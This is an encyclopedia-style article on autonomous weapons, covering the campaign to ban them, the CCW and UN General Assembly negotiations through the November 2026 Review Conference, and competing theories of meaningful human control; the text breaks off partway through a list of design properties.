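# Human control requirements as an alternative to banning autonomous weapons and advanced AI

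## Autonomous weapons and the call to ban them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013 governments have debated, mostly in Geneva, whether to prohibit such weapons, regulate them or leave them to the existing law of war. Proposals for a ban stalled, and many governments and campaigners began to demand instead that humans keep control over the use of force. Similar requirements now appear in civilian law, above all in the European Union's AI Act, and in proposals about the most advanced AI systems. But the argument started with a campaign for a prohibition, which forbids a class of weapon regardless of safeguards.

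### The weapon and the loop

People on opposite sides of the debate define autonomous weapons in much the same way, but they disagree about which weapons the definition covers. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, described weapons that can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator, and noted that both the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch endorsed that definition. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, found no consensus on what separates systems already in wide use from the "fully" autonomous ones that campaigners wanted to ban.

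Heyns contrasted "autonomous", which does not imply free will here, with "automatic". An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting, while an autonomous one can work in an open and changing setting, where its behaviour may be hard to foresee. The difference lies partly in the surroundings, so the same device may be quite predictable over empty sea and much less so over a town.

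Military writers describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as the pilot of a remotely operated drone does. A human on the loop watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone able to approve or stop it. Heyns doubted that a human on the loop can always intervene in practice. A machine may act in nanoseconds, on information the supervisor cannot practically access, and he counted such a supervisor as out of the loop. He also pointed to a "wider loop" that people never leave, since they still set the goals and decide to switch the weapon on. The time between those choices and the attack varies, as does how much people know when they make them.

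Five weapons show how wide the range is:

- A ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. The crew turns it on and can watch it work, but a missile leaves them only seconds to step in.
- An anti-personnel landmine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes near, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it went home. It has no means of identifying anyone, so many people would not call it autonomous at all. Still, no human being picks the victim.
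- A loitering munition that hunts radars, such as Israel's Harpy, flies over an area until it detects a radar's signal and then dives into the source. People choose the area and the kind of target. They do not choose the particular radar.
- A drone that steers itself only in its last seconds has a pilot for most of the flight. The pilot finds a truck on the video feed and marks it, and software holds the aim if jamming cuts the radio link. A person has chosen this target, but may not be able to call the drone back.
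- A swarm released to attack whatever fits a profile inside a set area leaves the most open. A commander marks out a zone on a map, sets a time limit, describes the target (armoured vehicles of a certain shape, say) and launches dozens of drones. At that moment nobody knows how many vehicles will match or what will be standing next to them.

Heyns wrote in 2013 that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, and he listed Phalanx and Harpy as systems with "various degrees of autonomy". It is hard to see why Harpy did not meet his own definition. That uncertainty has persisted, so a ban on autonomous weapons might cover a future class of robots or equipment that armies already own.

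### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds whoever uses any of these weapons. Three of its duties come up constantly.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Heyns gave the example of having to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are also protected, and either condition might be hard for a machine to recognise.

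Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, destroying a radar on the roof of an occupied apartment block might be lawful while it is guiding missiles at aircraft, but unlawful a week later, when the front has moved on and the radar no longer matters much. A seeker built to detect the radar's signal would pick up the same signal both times, and it cannot detect how many civilians are in the building or how the battle has changed.

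Precautions in attack are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians when planning and carrying out an attack. A commander might delay a strike on a factory until the day shift has left, or call it off when a school bus pulls up. If a weapon has no communication link to a person, attackers can take these precautions only before launching it.

### The case for a ban

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report. Human Rights Watch's announcement of the report, *Ban Killer Robots Before It's Too Late* (2012), urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively because of the danger to civilians. A coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in London on 23 April 2013. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban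 Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a comprehensive ban on development, production and use through an international treaty and national laws. Within a year the coalition had about 50 member organisations in some two dozen countries, according to Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014).

The campaign's case was partly legal. It argued that machines lack the judgement and grasp of context that distinction and proportionality require, and so would not comply with IHL. That is a prediction about technology, and Heyns, who shared much of the worry, set out the evidence against it. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire until somebody shoots at it, which a frightened soldier may not do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law.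 Heyns concluded that autonomous weapons might comply in some settings, such as returning fire on a traditional battlefield, and fail in others. If he is right, the legal argument supports a ban on certain uses better than a ban on the whole class. One precautionary reply, which Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* took up in 2015, is that where serious harm to civilians is likely, uncertainty about future technology is no reason to delay a ban.

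The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also asked who would be accountable if a robot unlawfully killed a family, whether the commander, the programmer, or one of the firms that made the sensors and the computer. Without a clear answer, all of them have less reason to be careful, and no one is punished for the killing. Heyns agreed that a robot has no moral agency and cannot bear responsibility. But he said robots might help provide evidence, since they can record their actions more fully than soldiers usually can.

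The argument from dignity is different because it would hold however much the machines improved. On this view, even a robot that never broke the law should not hold the power of life and death over people. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes Heyns as telling the Human Rights Council, "Machines lack morality and mortality." At the London launch, Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, spoke of "a fundamental moral line". Test results will not change anyone's mind about this argument, whether or not they find it compelling.

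Human Rights Watch tried to ground the moral argument in law by citing the Martens Clause, which dates back to the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch acknowledged that lawyers disagree about the clause's strength. Some treat those phrases as standards that a weapon can fail, while others use them only to help interpret the rest of the law.

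The campaign also warned of an arms race, and of wars that leaders would start more readily with fewer of their own soldiers at risk. Williams called human control "essential", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described its aim as a prohibition on taking the human out of the loop. In 2013 the ban and the control requirement were the same demand worded two ways, and they became separate demands only in the later negotiations. Heyns asked for less than the campaign did, recommending national moratoria and a high-level panel to work out a policy.

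### How the CCW decides

Governments took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty designed so that new protocols could be added. The convention itself contains general provisions, and each protocol restricts a particular kind of weapon. In November 2013 the 117 states then party to the treaty agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the next spring, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Three rounds of informal talks led to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has worked on the subject since 2017. States outside the treaty and non-governmental organisations may attend.

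The CCW now has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. This rule hampered the GGE in 2021. After three sessions, the group could not agree even on how to report its deliberations, and its chair attached a personal summary instead, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties worded the group's mandate to avoid a disagreement over the outcome. They asked it to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The question was still open three years later, when *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the Geneva meeting of 16 to 20 November 2026 as a discussion of what could form the basis of a future instrument.

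A protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so a reluctant government could let one pass and never join. Governments are seldom comfortable doing that, probably because a ban stigmatizes the weapon everywhere. They can instead bargain over the wording, and the consensus rule gives the least willing states great power to do so.

### Two precedents

Supporters of a ban point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers and the 1997 treaty on landmines. States adopted the laser protocol at a CCW review conference. They failed to agree on a landmine ban at the same conference, which led some of them to negotiate the 1997 treaty separately.

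Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC took up the cause and held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on how the lasers worked and how sudden blindness affects people. When the parties began preparing a review conference, they intended it to address landmines, and Sweden had to push hard to get lasers considered as well. In January 1995, only the United States opposed a protocol. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that the US delegate, Michael Matheson, held that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian gain.

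The United States changed its position within nine months. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy eyes, and governments could no longer treat the weapon as a distant possibility or as something only one or two armies had. Human Rights Watch published an investigation of American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced its support for a ban. According to Doswald-Beck, the few states most concerned still settled the hardest passages among themselves and presented the result as the only one possible.

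The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness as "their sole combat function or … one of their combat functions" (text from lagen.nu). It does not forbid production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four objected that this would require verification. Nor does the protocol cover blindness caused incidentally by a lawful laser, such as a range-finder. Although the protocol is narrow, Doswald-Beck called it the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon before it was used on the battlefield. Twenty years later, Crootof reported that no state had ever used such a laser in armed conflict. She still thought the protocol was a poor model for autonomous weapons, because states knew exactly what they were giving up and had other means of achieving the same ends.

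The conference broke down over landmines in Vienna and again failed to reach consensus in Geneva in January 1996. Out of frustration, an Austrian delegate, Werner Ehrlich, drafted a total ban, according to the Wikipedia article *Ottawa Treaty*. In May the CCW parties adopted tighter rules on mines, but not a ban. Canada then led a separate negotiation for governments that wanted one, and about 90 countries accepted the final text on 18 September 1997, as the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reported at the time. The treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines and requires states to destroy those they have. In December, 122 governments signed it in Ottawa, and by July 2024 it had 164 parties, according to CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*. The United States, Russia and China, which could have blocked a ban in the CCW, never joined.

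## How human control took the place of a ban in the negotiations

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British disarmament group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The group published *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* in April 2013, the month the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it co-founded, was launched. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 thought this promise meant little until ministers explained what kind of control they meant, and over what. British doctrine at the time applied the word "autonomous" only to machines that could understand "higher level intent and direction". The government could therefore renounce autonomous weapons and still build much simpler weapons that found their own targets.

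The paper asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, to spell out what this involved, and to accept the need for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. "Meaningful human control" therefore began as an argument for a ban. If a person must have real control over each attack, a weapon that attacks without it breaks the rule, however accurate it is. The word "individual" mattered because a general who sends such weapons to the front controls their deployment, but not the particular attack that kills somebody three hours later.

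The British government accepted half of this. In June 2013 a Foreign Office minister, Alistair Burt, told Parliament that Britain did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons and that existing law was enough to deal with them. Several large military powers later took similar positions, endorsing a human role but rejecting a new treaty.

### Why both sides could use the phrase

When the CCW parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban. Many more governments were willing to discuss human control, and the phrase became more common in the meetings from 2014 to 2016.

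One reason was the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons, since a ban might have covered Phalanx guns or Harpy munitions that a government already owned. A demand for human control focuses on the role of people instead of the type of machine, so a delegate could endorse it without conceding anything about the weapons their government already had.

The other reason was that the phrase could mean quite different things. A supporter of the ban would say that nobody controls an individual attack by the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, because nobody knows which radar it will hit or what is standing beside it. An officer who uses it could reply that people chose the area, the time and the type of target, and that this is what controlling a weapon has always meant. Both can sign a sentence requiring human control, though the supporter reads it as outlawing autonomous attack and the officer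 reads it as describing what the military already does.

The United States was more careful and avoided the phrase. It preferred the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive, which said that personnel should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) presented this to the other governments as existing policy. The paper's test was whether a weapon does what commanders and operators intend. A commander can exercise judgement entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still influence the weapon afterwards. That is probably why the Americans objected to a word that other military powers found harmless.

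By 2020, far more countries were calling for human control than for a ban. Human Rights Watch reviewed the stated positions of 97 countries that year and found that 30 wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the vast majority of the 97 regarded human control as critical.

### From a ban to a treaty about control

The Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily report from the meeting, Acheson (2017) reported that a majority of states already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. The United States did not, and its position paper for the session, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons in armed conflict.

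In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, meaning the selection and attack of targets. More states could support a treaty that required them to preserve human control than one that abolished a class of weapon they could not define. In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published elements for a treaty that opened with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force and set its prohibitions under that obligation. The campaign still wanted to prohibit some weapons, but a weapon would now be illegal because people could not control it, so the scope of the prohibitions depended on what counted as control.

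The consensus rule weakened this further. In 2018 the experts agreed on ten guiding principles, and in November 2019 the CCW parties endorsed a list of eleven. According to the principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure that such use is lawful. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear. In a statement to the group that March, Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that the draft used "responsibility" sometimes for legal responsibility and sometimes for what participants had been calling human control. It also pointed out that the principles did not name a treaty even as a potential goal, although most states present had called for one.

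The two meanings of responsibility are easy to confuse. A commander can be legally responsible for a strike they had no means of stopping. A government that opposed a treaty could therefore accept the principle on responsibility without changing any of its weapons.

### The Red Cross proposal and the Review Conference of 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC, which had until then avoided a firm position, recommended binding rules on autonomous weapons. It proposed banning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and over how wide an area they may operate, and on their use where civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

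This two-tier approach dealt with a problem that the proposed ban had faced since 2013. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons included equipment that navies had used for decades, so it could hardly call for a ban on all of them. Under its proposal, navies could still use a Phalanx gun against missiles over open sea, within limits, but a drone that hunted people would be prohibited. The two prohibitions rest on different grounds. Unpredictable weapons would be prohibited because their users do not control them. The rule against attacking people is closer to the original ban, since it would apply even to a machine that its operator understood perfectly.

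Other governments adopted the two-tier structure but changed what each tier covered. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed outlawing systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Armies are unlikely to want such systems, so states would give up very little under this upper tier. Nearly everything of practical importance falls into the lower tier.

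The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first serious chance to start negotiating a treaty. Most states that spoke wanted to do so. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, and Russia and India also resisted a treaty. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this opposition was enough to block negotiations. The conference told the experts to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022.

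### The General Assembly votes

Frustrated governments now had a reason to try the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution and no state has a veto. Regional meetings laid the groundwork. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica in February 2023. Ibero-American and Caribbean summits issued further declarations that year, according to a guide for diplomats by the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. In October, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to negotiate a treaty by 2026.

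Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons a few weeks later. The Future of Life Institute gives the vote as 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, which was the result in the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by a somewhat smaller margin, and two more resolutions followed.

| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstained | What it did |
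|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up consultations in New York, open to states outside the CCW |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Urged the CCW to finish its draft elements with a view to negotiations |

These majorities may overstate support for a treaty. None of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations, and a government could vote for a report or a round of consultations while opposing a treaty, as the United States did in 2023. In 2025 the United States voted against, as Russia had done from the start.

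### What six governments want

The United States has opposed a treaty fairly consistently. In early 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023), a defence news site, that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating one because states still had basic disagreements. It instead offered a declaration of non-binding best practices for all military AI. In its reply to the Secretary-General the next year, the United States defended the CCW as the proper forum because delegations there routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. It agreed that the experts were working towards "an instrument", which could be a political declaration or a treaty.

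Russia accepts that humans should retain control, but in a 2022 paper for the expert group it argued that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control, and that direct control need not be the only option. It considers existing law sufficient. It voted against the 2023 resolution, arguing that a second track in New York would undermine the CCW, where Russia can block a decision.

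China has said it supports a ban since April 2018, when it told the experts that the ban should cover the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. But it defines unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that the ban would have little effect. A weapon must meet all five of China's conditions: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be switched off once started, kills indiscriminately and evolves by itself beyond what people expect. An armed drone that could be switched off would therefore not be banned. China abstained in 2023.

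The United Kingdom still rules out weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase from its 2022 policy on military AI. It has long argued that IHL already provides an adequate framework. It voted for the 2023 resolution, and by November 2026 its position had shifted somewhat, as it joined France and Germany in proposing negotiations on an instrument whose legal status would stay open.

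Austria has wanted a binding treaty since 2018. At a conference on autonomous weapons that it hosted in Vienna in April 2024, its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called this "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and asked governments to make sure that humans decide who lives and dies. Austria still uses human control as an argument for prohibition, much as Article 36 did in its paper.

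The position of Turkey, a large exporter of armed drones, is harder to classify. Turkey abstained on the 2023 resolution, as did China, Israel and Iran, so it neither joined the push for a new process nor opposed it outright.

SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that public debate wrongly reduces the issue to a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one. The record supports this, since China's ban would forbid less than many of the regulations other states propose.

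### The draft of 2024 to 2026

Under the 2023 mandate, the group's Dutch chair began circulating a draft that changed after every session, which diplomats called a rolling text. Because the mandate left open whether the result would be a treaty, governments could work on content they might otherwise have refused to discuss. For the same reason, agreeing on every paragraph would not necessarily bring them closer to a treaty.

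Supporters tried to turn the draft into a commitment. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and the group was ready to begin. A year later, more than 70 states had taken that position.

The experts' final session met the same opposition as before. On 4 September 2026, its last scheduled day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. The group reached consensus overnight, after changes to the text, and the Netherlands welcomed a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). But Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute later told Reuters that the United States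 and Russia had weakened the text. The experts had agreed only on a text, and the Review Conference in November was to decide whether to negotiate on it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several incompatible proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on new rules. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had suggested a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on the opening day. The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year.

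The United States asked for five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. In its working paper of 4 November, summarised by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it argued that states can adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratified it and those that did not. It also said that no one had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that weapons that use autonomy well can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without it.

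The argument about civilians deserves a serious answer, because a missile that recognises its target may well hit fewer apartment blocks than an unguided shell. It is a reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but a weaker objection to the ICRC's proposal, which would leave many of them in use. The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with the proposed timetables. The United States wanted five years to write optional guidelines, while the president of the conference had proposed two for a protocol. The protocol would then have needed ratification, but that accounts for only part of the difference.

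Russia had not announced a position beforehand and fought mostly over procedure. It held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Its objections to the rules of procedure then forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, diplomats told Reuters, whose report Chronicle.lu published as *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had also expected Russia to try to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. The body meets for only five days and needs everyone's agreement, so using up time is a fairly effective form of opposition.

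Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, counts 130 countries that have at some time expressed support for a binding instrument. The CCW has fewer parties than that, so the count must include states with no vote in Geneva. The figure of more than 70 covers states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a third count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Reuters likewise put support at around 100. Edwards quotes the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, as saying that only about a dozen states are opposed.

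The talks overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and negotiators spent much of the night on a few words. Thöni said the 128 parties "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems over the next two years. Some countries had refused the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", Thöni told AFP, whose report appeared in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

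The United States did not get the five years it wanted or a promise that the instrument would be non-binding. The treaty's supporters got a deadline but no mandate to negotiate a protocol. Both sides could still argue in 2028 for the outcomes they had wanted in 2026.

News reports of the same night differed on what the talks had achieved. The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground", while AFP reported that countries had opened a path to an agreement. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a post on a Lausanne law professor's blog, placed a Swiss news summary describing a minimal consensus directly above the Swiss foreign ministry's announcement of "a significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, hailed an achievement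 but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The conference adopted a mandate, so "collapse" is the wrong word for it. The mandate went a little further than earlier ones. In 2021 the parties asked their experts to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. Thöni expects the work to separate the weapons that IHL forbids from those that states may regulate, which is the two-tier approach in outline. But if the experts keep deciding by consensus, any government that blocked a binding text in November can block the recommendation for one in 2028.

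Some campaigners no longer accept that arrangement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged states to take the issue to another assembly. States could use the General Assembly or a separate conference of willing governments, like the one that produced the landmine treaty. Either route could go ahead without the consent of Russia or the United States, but it could not bind them to the result.

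## What makes human control meaningful

If states agree in 2028 that people must control autonomous weapons, each government will have to work out which of its own weapons comply. Campaigners, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have proposed tests since 2013, and they agree about the extreme cases. Somebody who kills with an axe controls the axe. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and a weapon that fires at each press. The person fires every shot with no idea what the target is. The proposals agree that this person lacks meaningful control, but differ over what is missing.

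### Control over each attack

Article 36's 2013 paper set out a short list of requirements, which Horowitz and Scharre summarise as information, action and accountability. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the objective, the weapon's effects and why the system suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

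Three years later Article 36 (2016) gave the CCW delegates a longer version with four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to the people using it;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of stepping in later;
- accountability that covers the commander and also the wider system that produces the weapon and supplies the information.

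The paper's most original argument is about the word "attack". In international humanitarian law, the duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can have such a duty. On this view, a machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process whose lawfulness a commander assessed beforehand, not applying the law itself. So however good the machine's sensors are, a person has to make that assessment for each attack, and the machine may not go on from one attack to another by itself.

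Much then depends on how much counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack can involve many shots at many objects. But if a commander could call a week of fighting across a province one attack, a single decision would cover all of it, and Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would lead to the term being stretched in this way. The paper sets no limit in hours or square kilometres. Instead, it states that in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable and less under human control. A commander can use this comparison to choose between two missions, but not to judge whether either is acceptable.

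The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They are right about full awareness. Their point about recall is weaker, because a rock is in the air for a few seconds, while a lot can change on the ground during a long search for a target. The Harpy NG, a version of Israel's radar-hunting munition, can search for up to nine hours, according to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021).

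### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from weapons that armies already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. At least 30 countries had defensive systems, like the Phalanx, that people supervise without approving each shot. The two authors took it that people do control these weapons, and looked for what the cases have in common. They arrived at three components:

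- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it effectively, and its operators have proper training.

An operator does not need complete information. For example, a pilot can rely on a colleague's choice of target, provided the colleague remains responsible for that choice. The operator also does not need to be able to recall the weapon if they understand how it will behave after launch. Testing and training are among the requirements because a weapon that is lawful when it works properly may attack many wrong targets when it malfunctions.

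A definition of meaningful human control built to fit existing weapons can hardly be used to criticise how those weapons are controlled. Horowitz and Scharre argue that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons nobody objects to, and they are probably right. But their paper also mentions a reason for concern about current practice. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. In an April 2015 statement, CNAS (2015) was more cautious, describing how people control weapons now and leaving open whether the CCW should adopt the concept at all.

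### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory comes from the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) draws on the free will debate about what it takes for people to control their own actions. It borrows John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's answer that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while somebody in the street needs help may fully accept the reasons for going out, but the phobia keeps those reasons from having any effect. A victim of brainwashing does respond to reasons, but they are someone else's.

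Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they turn these two requirements into conditions on the weapon and its users.

The **tracking** condition requires the system to demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the result. It is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what the system would do if the circumstances were different. For example, the system would have to register whether or not children were present at the target. Its behaviour must also change with the commander's reasons, so that it holds fire if children are present but not if they are absent.

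A good test record does not establish this, because a system can pass its tests by relying on the wrong features. The paper describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and sorted new ones correctly. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a targeting system might pick out enemy tanks in every trial by relying on some feature of the terrain, and its users would find out only when they moved it to another front.

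The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but no one person has all of it, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control. This case is probably the part of the theory most useful to an army, since better training could prevent it.

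### Why the button matters so little

On this account, pressing a button is not sufficient for control. The person with the light bulb fails both conditions. They would press the button whether the bulb signalled a tank or a school bus, so the weapon does not respond to any of their reasons, and they understand nothing about its effects. The same is true of an officer who approves targets on a screen without the time or means to check them. If the officer would have approved a school as readily as a barracks, the approval has no influence on what the weapon responds to.

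Pressing a button is not necessary either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control an outcome from a distance and well in advance. A ship's gun can meet both conditions even if its crew press nothing for each incoming missile, provided that the gun would not fire on an airliner and an officer on board understands when it might do so and that they would have to answer for the mistake. People can also establish control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may be under meaningful human control if the city gives the car a separate lane.

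The two philosophers' view falls between two others. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda has argued that commanders keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that the procedures are enough. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge, among other things, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether the staff could switch it off in time. The general may not know all this even if a rule requires it. The two philosophers also thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings.

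Under this theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Many people will find this odd, but it makes sense if the aim is to identify who is to blame. A treaty requiring only this kind of control would therefore not forbid the attack, and other rules would have to. The theory also does not settle whether the system should track the reasons of the commander, the designers or the legislators. Its proponents accept that people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

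### Four properties for designers

An engineer could not build a system from those two conditions alone. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), written by a group at Delft that included van den Hoven, derives from them four properties that are more concrete. It illustrates these with self-driving cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

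- The designers state explicitly in which situations the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within those limits.
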